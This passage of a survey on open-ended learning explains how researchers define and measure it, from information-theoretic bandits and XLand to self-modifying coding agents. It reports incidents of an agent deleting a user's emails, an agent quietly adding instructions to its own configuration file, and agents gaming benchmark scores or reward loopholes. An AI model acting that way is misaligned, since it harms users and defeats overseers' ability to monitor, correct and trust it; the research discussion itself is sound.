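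The process must therefore produce infinitely many different things, which rules out an agent that switches forever among a few familiar strategies, but little else. Sigaud and colleagues point out that an agent could set itself the goal of counting to 10, then to 11, then to 12, and satisfy an undemanding observer forever. It could also aim for higher and higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. Hughes and colleagues' definition would exclude the counting agent for any observer who spotted the pattern, because the next goal would then be perfectly predictable.

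The obvious fix is to count only what the observer finds substantially or interestingly new. Sigaud and colleagues also suggest that an agent might have to keep inventing new kinds of goals, not only new goals of the same kind, but they admit that the new kinds could be trivial too.

They say the main limitation of their work is that the definition doesn't require the agent's performance to improve. An agent could meet it by continually receiving new goals, even if it failed at all of them or forgot each skill after learning the next. They treat remembering old skills as a separate property, lifelong learning, which an agent may combine with open-endedness.

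Their definition is hard to test because it concerns an infinite future. One method is to plot how many different goals an agent has discovered and see whether the curve flattens. A curve that is still rising is encouraging, but it could flatten later. Another method is to let the agent explore an environment without guidance and then test it on a representative sample of tasks from that environment. This allows comparison of two agents that have practised completely different things. But Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure open-endedness itself, and an examiner must decide which tasks are representative.

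### Does novelty make a system unsafe?

If a system will always do something harder to predict, a safety test today may be weak evidence of what it will do next year. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue for caution on this basis in *Position*. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and define the estimated risk of a future artifact as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows now. An artifact is acceptable if its risk is below some threshold. A safety certificate fails over time if one artifact's risk is below the threshold and a later artifact's risk is above it.

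The novelty condition implies that an observer who stops watching will become less and less able to predict the system, but not that the system will become more dangerous. For example, the running total of a series of coin flips keeps getting harder to predict, but it is harmless. Sheth and colleagues recognise part of this gap. They note that their claim about misalignment, or departure from human values, doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a separate account of what people value.

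Under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching will predict each future artifact better. In the example of the growing designer, an inspector who comes every day faces at most one unfamiliar principle, while one who comes every ten days may face ten. So the definition supports inspecting the system repeatedly, often enough to keep up with it, much more strongly than it supports the claim that such systems can't be made safe.

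The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite are mixed evidence. In one, an agent on the OpenClaw platform began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. This failure is serious, but it could happen to any agent with a long task and a short memory, whether or not the agent was producing anything new. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. That is closer to the problem they describe, because an inspection on the first day would have examined the agent before these changes.

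### Counting only the information an agent needs

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent may keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They want to count information only if the agent needs it to perform better.

The setting is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one action from a set and receives a reward. Its actions don't change the situation it faces next. The agent starts out uncertain about some facts, written θ (theta), that determine how good each action is.

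Their central idea is the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ (rho), which is the least information about θ that an agent's choice must carry if its expected reward is to reach ρ:

B(ρ) = the lowest possible I(θ; *A*), over all ways of choosing an action *A* with an expected reward of at least ρ.

Here I(θ; *A*) is mutual information, the average information gain about θ from learning which action the agent chose. An action picked blindly carries none. (Despite the name, Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats.)

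Suppose a cleaning robot has eight fluids, each equally likely to be the only one that removes a stain, and removing the stain earns 1 point. A blind guess has an expected reward of 0.125, so the bit-equivalent of that reward is zero. To be right half the time, the robot's choice must carry at least 0.41 nats of information about which fluid works, and to be right every time it must carry ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

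No reward in a bandit with eight actions, or "arms", has a bit-equivalent above 2.08 nats. The agent can use what it knows only to choose one of the eight actions, and 2.08 nats are always enough to specify which one. Further information may be interesting, but it can't improve the choice.

Zhu and Van Roy judge an agent over time by converting its expected reward at each step to its bit-equivalent and averaging the results over the first *T* steps. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to *T*. An agent that does so achieves open-ended learning. An environment with eight arms is not open-ended, because the average can never exceed 2.08.

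Rising rewards aren't enough either. Suppose an agent knows that a dial gives as many points as the number it is set to, with no upper limit. The agent can get a million points by setting the dial to a million, but the bit-equivalent is still zero because the agent had nothing to find out.

### Why plenty of information isn't enough

Zhu and Van Roy prove that the average bit-equivalent can never exceed the total information an agent has gained about its environment. If that total grows more slowly than time, as it does in many standard bandits with ordinary random noise, the environment can't be open-ended. But an environment can fail to be open-ended even if the total grows as fast as time, and this is how their definition differs from curiosity.

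Suppose each of the eight fluids has an exact strength between 0 and 1, and the robot can measure it without error. A single measurement gives infinite information, because the strength has infinitely many decimal places. Ten extra decimal places alone provide 23 nats. A knowledge-seeking agent would have reason to keep measuring, but the first few digits are usually enough to identify the strongest fluid, and the bit-equivalent never exceeds 2.08 nats.

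An infinite supply of fluids doesn't help if their strengths are independent and come from the same distribution. After *T* attempts the robot has tried at most *T* fluids, and it learns nothing about the others from them. The only useful information its choice can carry is which of the tried fluids is best, which is at most ln *T* nats. After a million attempts this limit is 13.8 nats, and another million attempts raise it by only 0.7. The robot could go on learning about new fluids at a steady rate, but less and less of what it learned would improve its choice.

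The bit-equivalent answers the complaint that, for a curious system, facts about pebbles count as much as facts about medicines. If the reward doesn't depend on which pebble is heavier, learning this adds nothing to the bit-equivalent.

### An environment that always has more to teach

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that does meet their definition, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like a control panel with infinitely many switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite set of them and receives the sum of their values, plus random noise. Each value comes independently from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, so only about 16% of the switches have positive values. Leaving every switch off earns zero.

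Consider the first 100 switches. Turning them all on blindly has an expected reward of −100. An agent that knew the sign of every value would turn on only the positive ones, about 16 of them, worth about 0.53 each. The exact formula uses φ(1) = 0.2420, the height of the standard normal curve at 1, and the 0.1587 of its area that lies beyond 1:

expected reward per switch = 0.2420 − 0.1587 = 0.0833

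For 100 switches this comes to about 8.3. The information in the choice is the uncertainty about which switches are positive:

nats per switch = −0.1587 ln 0.1587 − 0.8413 ln 0.8413 = 0.437

So the agent needs at most 43.7 nats to earn an expected reward of 8.3. If it instead looks at the first 267 switches and turns on only those worth more than 1, it earns about the same reward, and its choice carries only about 29 nats. Zhu and Van Roy prove that any way of choosing requires at least 2 nats per unit of expected reward, so a reward of 8.3 requires at least 16.7.

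That lower limit makes the environment open-ended. An agent can raise its reward forever only by acquiring information in proportion, and there are always more switches to learn about.

### Learning a little more at a time

Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, fails here. At each step it draws one set of values at random from its current beliefs and acts as if those values were true. This works well with a few arms, because the agent tries arms that might be good and its beliefs become more accurate as the results come in.

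With 100 untested switches, the random draw will make about 16 look positive, and the agent will turn those on. But the draw doesn't depend on the switches' real values, which still average −1, so the agent can expect a reward of about −16. With 1,000 untested switches, it can expect about −159. With infinitely many, it would try to turn on infinitely many at once, which isn't a permitted action.

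Permanently limiting the agent to the first 100 switches solves this but caps what it can learn. The switches can be set in 2^100 ways, so choosing one setting takes at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3 nats, of information.

Zhu and Van Roy's variant raises the limit gradually. It divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In each period, it uses ordinary Thompson sampling on a fixed number of switches proportional to the period's length. If the designer allowed one switch for every 100 steps, the agent would use 10 switches in a period of 1,024 steps and 20 in the next. This gives the agent time to learn about the switches it has before it gets more.

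The expected reward per step then grows in proportion to time, and so does the average bit-equivalent, because each unit of reward requires at least 2 nats. No agent can exceed this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a very conservative limit on switches, about one per 20,000 steps, so it shows that the method eventually works but not that it works quickly.

The designer sets the schedule for when the agent becomes more ambitious, and Zhu and Van Roy warn that this could make the method fragile in practice. They leave designing agents that don't need a schedule to later work. They also leave to later work extending the definition to environments that change or in which an action affects what happens next, and a robot in a real office faces both conditions.

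### Reward returns

The bit-equivalent excludes the running total of coin flips and the worn gearbox because neither helps an agent earn more reward. This only works if someone has already supplied a reward, which brings back all the difficulties of choosing one. If each switch on the panel were a loophole in the scoring rule, an agent that kept discovering loopholes would count as an open-ended learner by this definition, and it would get more credit for more intricate loopholes.

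This definition also depends on an observer, through the starting probabilities for θ. Zhu and Van Roy describe these as the uncertainty of the agent's designer before the agent begins. A designer who already knew the value of every switch could write the best settings into the program, and every reward level the agent could then reach would have a bit-equivalent of zero. The panel would no longer be open-ended, just as Go isn't open-ended for someone who knows the perfect strategy.

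Needing more information also doesn't mean achieving much more. In another version of the panel, the switches determine the agent's expected reward through a curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment is open-ended too. They show that an agent needs at least 7.8 nats of information for an expected reward of 0.99, 12.4 for 0.999 and 17.0 for 0.9999. Each further 9 adds 4.6 nats to this lower bound but improves the reward by only a tenth as much as the previous 9 did. After reaching 0.9999, an agent could keep learning forever in this sense and raise its expected reward by less than 0.0001.

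When two agents face the same bandit, comparing their bit-equivalents adds little to comparing their expected rewards, because a higher expected reward can never have a lower bit-equivalent. The bit-equivalent is more useful when the bandits differ, because it is measured in nats, which don't depend on the scale of the rewards. If one robot's performance requires 5 nats and another's requires 20, the second robot needed to know more, but its task isn't necessarily more important. The first robot might be choosing the right medicine and the second arranging pebbles.

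## Scoring an agent on many tasks at once: XLand

An agent with a single reward improves when it earns more of it, but an agent with a huge number of tasks, each with its own reward, will usually get better at some and worse at others. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind had to decide what counts as improvement in that situation. They trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D playground in which a program generates the tasks.

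### Worlds, games and goals

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is a walled landscape of floors and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

The game gives every player a goal built from simple facts, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". Goals can combine these facts using "and" and "or". An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is true. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

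These few ingredients produce an enormous number of tasks. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10^16 landscapes, and about 200 basic facts allow more than 10^37 two-player games. The agent receives its own view of the scene and its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its score, so it must judge from what it sees whether it is succeeding.

### Picking tasks and passing on skills

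Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Before using a task for training, the program has the agent and a player that acts at random each play it for ten episodes. It accepts the task if the agent rarely scores high but reliably beats the random player, and if the random player does badly. One example setting rejects any task on which the agent ever scores more than 450 points. Stooke and colleagues mention that an earlier version of the agent could replace the random player, which would make the filter test something close to learning progress.

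The XLand program trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds for accepting tasks. From time to time it compared two agents, and if one was better, it replaced the other with a copy of the better one and slightly changed the copy's thresholds. The definition of "better" therefore determined which agents remained in the population.

Training ran for five generations. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of opponents and became a teacher for the next generation, whose new networks learned partly by imitating it. In the first two generations, agents earned reward alternately for achieving their goal and for undoing it. This encouraged them to move things around, but it would be a poor final standard, because an agent could earn reward forever by picking up a ball and putting it down. From the third generation onwards, agents trained on the ordinary points.

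### When one agent is better than another

An agent could earn 800 points for holding a ball that starts in plain sight but only 100 for competing for a cube, so the easy task would dominate its average score. Judging agents by their worst task doesn't work either, since a single impossible task would give them all zero.

Stooke and colleagues instead divide an agent's score on each game by the best score that any known agent, or mixture of known agents, can get. They sort these normalised scores from worst to best and read off the percentiles. The 10th percentile, for instance, is the score the agent matches or beats on 90% of games. One agent counts as better than another if it is no worse at any percentile from the 0th to the 50th and better at one or more.

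Here is an example with made-up scores, with the normalised score in brackets:

| Task | Best known score | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a ball in plain sight | 800 | 800 (1.0) | 400 (0.5) |
| Find and hold a hidden ball | 400 | 360 (0.9) | 200 (0.5) |
| Put a cube on a ledge | 200 | 0 (0) | 100 (0.5) |
| Take a cube from an opponent | 100 | 0 (0) | 30 (0.3) |

The specialist has the higher average, both in points (290 against 182.5) and in normalised scores (0.475 against 0.45). Sorted from worst to best, its normalised scores are 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.0, and the all-rounder's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The all-rounder is ahead at every percentile from the lowest to the median, where it has 0.5 and the specialist has 0.45 (halfway between 0 and 0.9). It is therefore the better agent by the percentile rule.

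The two methods disagree because the percentile rule ignores the top half of the scores. An agent ahead at every percentile up to the 100th would always have the higher normalised average too. Stooke and colleagues stopped at the 50th so that an agent that excelled at fewer than half the games and scored nothing on the rest would lose to a broader one. This is a sensible way to judge general ability, but someone who only needed an agent to fetch balls would prefer the specialist.

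Suppose a third agent has a normalised score of 0.4 on every task. It beats the all-rounder at the bottom, by 0.4 to 0.3, but loses at the median, by 0.4 to 0.5, so neither is better. Training sometimes requires a choice even when there is no clear winner. From the third generation on, the program compared agents at only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles when deciding whether to overwrite one. Stooke and colleagues picked each generation's teacher by a single number. In the first two generations, this was the share of tasks on which an agent scored any points, and after that it was the agent's 10th-percentile score.

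An agent can also improve by this rule while losing a skill, because the sorted scores don't show which task each one came from. If the all-rounder dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 at holding the ball in plain sight but rose from 0.3 to 0.5 at taking the cube, its sorted scores would become 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which count as better. Jiang and colleagues' definition of generality compares agents task by task, so it would not rank the new version higher if 0.5 were the lowest acceptable score.

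### What the agents could do in 2021

The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. None of them appeared in training. Scores rose substantially between the second generation and the fifth:

| Result on the test set | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any points | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 0.23 | 0.82 |
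| Normalised score, median | 0.79 | 1.12 |

The median could exceed 1 because the test scores were relative to a fixed set of earlier agents. The first row is a generous measure, since a single point out of a possible 900 is enough. Choosing suitable training tasks seems to have mattered a lot. In a separate experiment, removing that part of the system cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%.

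The agents never scored on some of the test tasks. Almost all of these required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one task a physics bug put the object out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged that no human could solve them either. The final agent scored on all the other test tasks.

The agent did less well on 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, some of them unlike anything in training. It averaged 585 points, which is at least 65% of what a perfect player could get. It built a ramp by freezing a slab in place, but failed when it needed several ramps. It fell into inescapable chasms, which it had never met in training. It also failed to lead a player onto the right floor when that player was following it.

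The agent learned an easy version of that last task after half an hour of further training. Across a selection of the hand-made tasks, the extra training raised its average from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, while a new network trained for the same time reached 9%. This is better evidence of useful learning than the percentiles alone, because it shows that the agent's earlier practice helped it learn other tasks.

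### Judging newer agents

Some later work uses a simpler comparison. *SIMA 2* (2025) compares an agent for virtual worlds with its predecessor, SIMA 1, on new tasks in familiar games, to test whether it performs better, and on games it never saw in training, to test whether it is more general. SIMA 2 did better on both. In the unfamiliar games, ASKA and the Minecraft-based MineDojo, it could do non-trivial tasks where SIMA 1 struggled. The paper suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a person new to these games. However, two games are a small sample of possible worlds, and beating one predecessor doesn't show how much better an agent could be.

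### Counting new challenges solved

XLand's test requires someone to choose a set of tasks beforehand. A system that keeps inventing its own tasks may outgrow any such set, so some researchers count the challenges it invents and solves.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) introduced an algorithm that makes randomly changed copies of its environments and favours the copies that differ most from the existing ones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) improved the algorithm and tested it on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own agent, but an agent from another course can replace it if the newcomer does well on that course.

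Their version measures a course's novelty by how the agents rank on it. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first on a course full of stumps. The more a course's ranking differs from earlier ones, the more novel the course is. The agents thus fill the role that an observer has in other definitions of novelty.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure of progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and an agent later solves it. Suppose the system creates ten environments, of which three are too easy and two are too hard. If agents eventually solve four of the other five, ANNECS rises by four.

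The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because it could build only a few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced version's count was still climbing at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. The later courses were hard enough that standard algorithms with the same computing budget failed on them, even when the researchers raised the ground gradually from flat to its full height. POET's agents had evidently learned something from the order of their challenges that direct practice did not provide.

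But a rising ANNECS count doesn't show that any one agent is becoming more capable, because POET's agents tend to specialise and ANNECS measures the whole population. The count also can't fall, so it wouldn't show a lost skill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic might see POET as a nearly random walk through possible problems. They reply that its agents learned meaningful skills, such as crossing very rough ground and bracing for a landing, but this relies on people to recognise which skills are useful.

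### Choosing tasks by regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, choose training tasks by regret. Measuring it requires the best achievable score, which nobody knows for a newly invented maze, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its score as a substitute:

estimated regret = second agent's score − learner's score

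A third network designs the mazes. It and the second agent learn to increase the estimated regret, while the learner tries to reduce it. With made-up scores:

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding but passable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The designer gains nothing by walling off the exit, which it would do if it were rewarded simply for making the learner fail. Once the learner masters the winding maze, the designer has to build something harder. In the experiments, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against a designer rewarded only for making them fail.

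The accuracy of the estimate depends on the second agent's ability. If a maze has a solution that neither agent can find, its estimated regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for using it. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, also found that in a car-racing game PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. A variant that also replayed earlier tracks brought back the more complex ones.

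Luck can also inflate the estimate. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the second agent's best attempt with the learner's average. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each attempt scores 1 or 0, and each agent makes four attempts. The second agent has a 15/16 chance of scoring 1 at least once, so its expected best score is about 0.94, while the learner's expected average is 0.5. The estimated regret is then about 0.44 on average, although there is nothing to learn. Jiang and colleagues note that averaging performance over a batch of attempts removes this kind of noise.

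### An endless supply of mazes

Minqi Jiang and his co-authors also make a broader objection. A process that trains an agent on an endless series of mazes, and enlarges the agent's memory as the mazes grow, could score highly on novelty forever, yet the agent would only ever be good at mazes. ANNECS has the same weakness, because it counts environments that the agent struggles with before solving, and each new maze may be one of them. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising ANNECS as a sign that an algorithm keeps producing novel and interesting environments, but the count could keep rising with new mazes that are no longer interesting.

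The objection also applies to regret, since a maze that only the second agent can solve has high regret whether or not mazes matter. XLand's percentiles are less vulnerable to it because the test tasks aren't generated by the learning process. An agent that practised only mazes would do badly on a test that also included hide and seek.

Jiang and colleagues suggest steering the search for new tasks towards a set of "seed" tasks that people care about. In simplified form, their rule is

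priority = learning potential + *a* × distance from tasks already found − *b* × distance from the seed tasks,

where *a* and *b* are positive weights. The second term discourages yet another maze, and the third keeps the search relevant. People can change the seeds and their weights as the process runs. The danger is that a large *b* would exclude odd-looking tasks that turn out to be useful stepping stones. Jiang and colleagues offer this as a guide for choosing tasks, and they regard a general measure of open-ended learning as an unsolved problem.

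*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) varies the rules of its mazes as well as their layout. Its extensions add items, types of cell and actions. A flashlight, for example, lets the agent see into a neighbouring cell without moving there, and the agent has to work out when this saves steps. Such additions make it harder for researchers to prepare an agent by hand, and they test more than the persistence that bigger mazes require, but a person still has to invent each one.

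### Who chose the tasks?

Every task in XLand has a fixed reward, though there is no single reward for the whole system. DeepMind's researchers built all of these rewards from whether things are near, on, holding or seeing one another. XLand's goals therefore can't include keeping a promise or cleaning a floor, and an agent's improvement in XLand is little evidence that it would do either better.

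The individual rewards can also have loopholes. In one hand-made task, the agent earns points while a sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom of a slope nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning points while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope and blocked its way down, which is closer to what the designers had in mind. If exploiting a loophole earns as many points as the intended behaviour, both get the same percentile.

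How agents compare depends on the mix of tasks as well as the rewards. Suppose an examiner adds 26 tasks to the earlier example, half of them like holding the visible ball and half like finding the hidden one, and each agent scores as it did before. The specialist still scores zero on two tasks, but these are now less than 7% of the total. At the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles it scores 0.9 and the all-rounder 0.5, so a training program that checked only those three percentiles would overwrite the all-rounder. The full rule would rank neither above the other, because the specialist still scores zero at the lowest percentiles. Stooke and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of accidental bias by spreading their test games evenly over different levels of competition and complexity, but they had to decide which differences between games to balance.

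Part of XLand's standard corrected itself during training, because each new generation of agents could raise the best known scores. An agent that had seemed excellent could then turn out to be mediocre without playing any worse. Updating the best scores improves the estimate of how well an agent can do a task, but it can't add a missing kind of task or remove a bad one. When the final agent scored nothing on 5% of the test, the researchers had to look at the games to learn that the tasks were at fault.

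## Self-modifying agents and the tests that accept their changes

XLand's training program copied and replaced agents, but no agent could change how it learned. Some newer agents rewrite their own code, including the code they use to make later changes. Each rewrite produces a different learner, and whether it is kept usually depends on an acceptance test, a procedure that must finish and return yes or no.

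The strictest acceptance test is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The idea dates from 2003 and remains impractical because nobody can prove, for example, that an extra search tool will help an AI agent more than confuse it. Other early programs relied on people. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could change its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

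### An archive of agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with benchmark tests. The system improves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a surrounding program that supplies its instructions and tools. The agents rewrite this program, while the model stays fixed.

The system began with one simple agent that could run shell commands and edit files. It then repeated this cycle 80 times:

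1. Pick a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Use a fixed prompt to turn the parent's benchmark records into an idea for a new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. A weak agent may contain an idea that pays off several generations later, much as robots that moved away from the exit turned out to be useful in novelty search. Benchmark scores matter when the system picks parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a successor system that picks them in much the same way:

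weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The midpoint is the average score of the three best agents, and an agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive contains three agents, so the midpoint is 0.4:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 0.73 × 1/4 = 0.18 | 26% |
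| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 × 1/2 = 0.25 | 36% |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 38% |

Agent C has the lowest score but the best chance of selection, because the system has not yet tried to build on it. If all three agents had the same number of children, Agent A would have the best chance.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs.

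*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published comparisons between the full system and simpler versions. When the original agent wrote every modification, the SWE-bench score still reached 39%, so 19 of the 30 percentage points the full system gained did not require the agents to get better at modifying agents. When each new agent replaced the last one, without an archive, the score reached only 23%.

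Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at rewriting itself. This is plausible because rewriting itself is a coding task, but a benchmark score is only a proxy for that ability. They observed one agent gaming its score, an example of reward misspecification in a system that selects agents by their test results.

### Making the improver editable

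The assumption that an agent gets better at editing its own code as it gets better at its task doesn't hold outside coding, for example when the task is writing poetry. The fixed prompt that suggests new features is also specific to coding.

A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with an instruction to change any part of the code. It can rewrite prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way the program calls the language model. It can't change the language model, the tasks, the evaluation or the number of iterations. In the main experiments it also can't change how the system picks parents, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary results with that part editable. They point out that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if only its hardware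 and its objective.

Each method was run five times, and the reported results are medians on test tasks that played no part in choosing agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system's score rose from 0.084 to 0.267. This is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, though the new system had no instructions designed for coding.

The next experiment trained agents on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, and a simulated four-legged robot then learned from that reward. During training the robot had to walk forward, but the final test asked for a reward that would make it raise its body as high as possible. The median test scores were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

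| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

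The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much the agents learned about judging papers, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. One agent's stored notes describe a version that agreed with 38% of the conferences' acceptances and 88% of their rejections, for an accuracy of 63%. Those figures are consistent only if the conferences had accepted about half of the papers. If the test set had the same balance, an agent that guessed at random in the right format would have scored about 0.5. Several of the zeros lower in the table may also be due as much to formatting problems as to poor judgement.

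The robotics result is easier to interpret. When the reward was the robot's height, which is also what the test measures, the score was 0.348 because the robot tended to just stand tall. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, which worked better for training than rewarding height directly.

The hyperagents beat the versions without an editable meta agent or an archive by a statistically significant margin on both tasks. They did not significantly beat the Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts adapted by hand, so the main benefit may be that nobody had to adapt the prompts. Five runs are also few for such claims. The comparisons used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose exact form can give *p* < 0.05 with five pairs of runs only if it is one-sided and every pair favours the same method.

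### Judging an agent by the agents it produces

A high task score doesn't show that an agent is good at improving agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore introduced improvement@k. A meta agent may produce up to *k* new task agents, without changing itself, and its score is

improvement@k = test score of the best agent produced − test score of the starting agent.

The "best" agent is the one with the highest score on a separate validation set, so a lucky test result doesn't count in its favour.

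They took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robot rewards and set them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts. To find out what carried over, they transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately, and allowed 50 iterations each time:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Improvement@50 |
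|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. This is good evidence that the hyperagents had learned something about making improvements, not just about reviewing papers or training robots. Some had built a memory to record what had worked and what to try next. Without being told to, one had written a performance tracker that subtracted its average score over an earlier period from its average over a recent one, which is a version of learning progress.

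The gain may be overstated, because the original task agent again scored zero by answering in the wrong format. A transferred meta agent may also save time without achieving much more in the end. In a longer, 200-iteration experiment in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with previous practice reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

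Improvement@k also depends on the starting agent. When a transferred meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a strong human-designed grader, 200 iterations raised the test score only from 0.670 to 0.700. That gain of 0.03 may have been harder to achieve than most of the 0.62 gained when starting from an agent that couldn't format its answers. Improvement@k is a fair way to compare two improvers only if both start from the same agent and face the same tasks.

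*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that the evaluator must stay fixed and must not be chosen by the improving process. Otherwise an agent could appear to become a better improver by switching to an easier test. The paper also distinguishes between reaching a given score more easily and making a comparable further improvement more easily. An agent might quickly build a grader that scores 0.6 without being any better at getting from 0.6 to 0.7.

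The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar idea to choose parents. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, it scores an agent by pooling the results of its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 20 tasks:

| | Agent's own result | Results of two descendants | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
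| Agent A | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 and 4 of 20 | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 and 13 of 20 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

A is the better agent by its own result, but the clade score favours B because changes to B have tended to help, while changes to A have tended to do damage. The system uses Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, instead of always taking the clade with the highest percentage. A clade with few results might just have been unlucky, and Thompson sampling still gives uncertain clades some chances.

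Improvement@k counts only the best agent produced, whereas the clade score also counts the failures. The clade score takes little computation because it reuses existing test results, but it provides little information about an agent with no descendants yet. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the score's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. An actual system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far and their results on the tasks it has given them.

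### Why no acceptance test is perfect

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any acceptance test could accept every real improvement and nothing else. The test can be any program that always halts. An agent is also a program, and its true score may depend on what it would do if it ran forever.

For the proof they use a very simple score. An agent scores 1 if, when it receives the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so that its score is 0, and somebody proposes a replacement that works like this:

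1. Run the acceptance test to find out whether it would accept this replacement.
2. If it would, output 0.
3. If it wouldn't, output 1.

| Verdict of the test | Replacement's output | Replacement's score | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The test accepted an agent that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The test rejected a real improvement |

Whatever the verdict, it is wrong. The replacement is bad if accepted and good if rejected.

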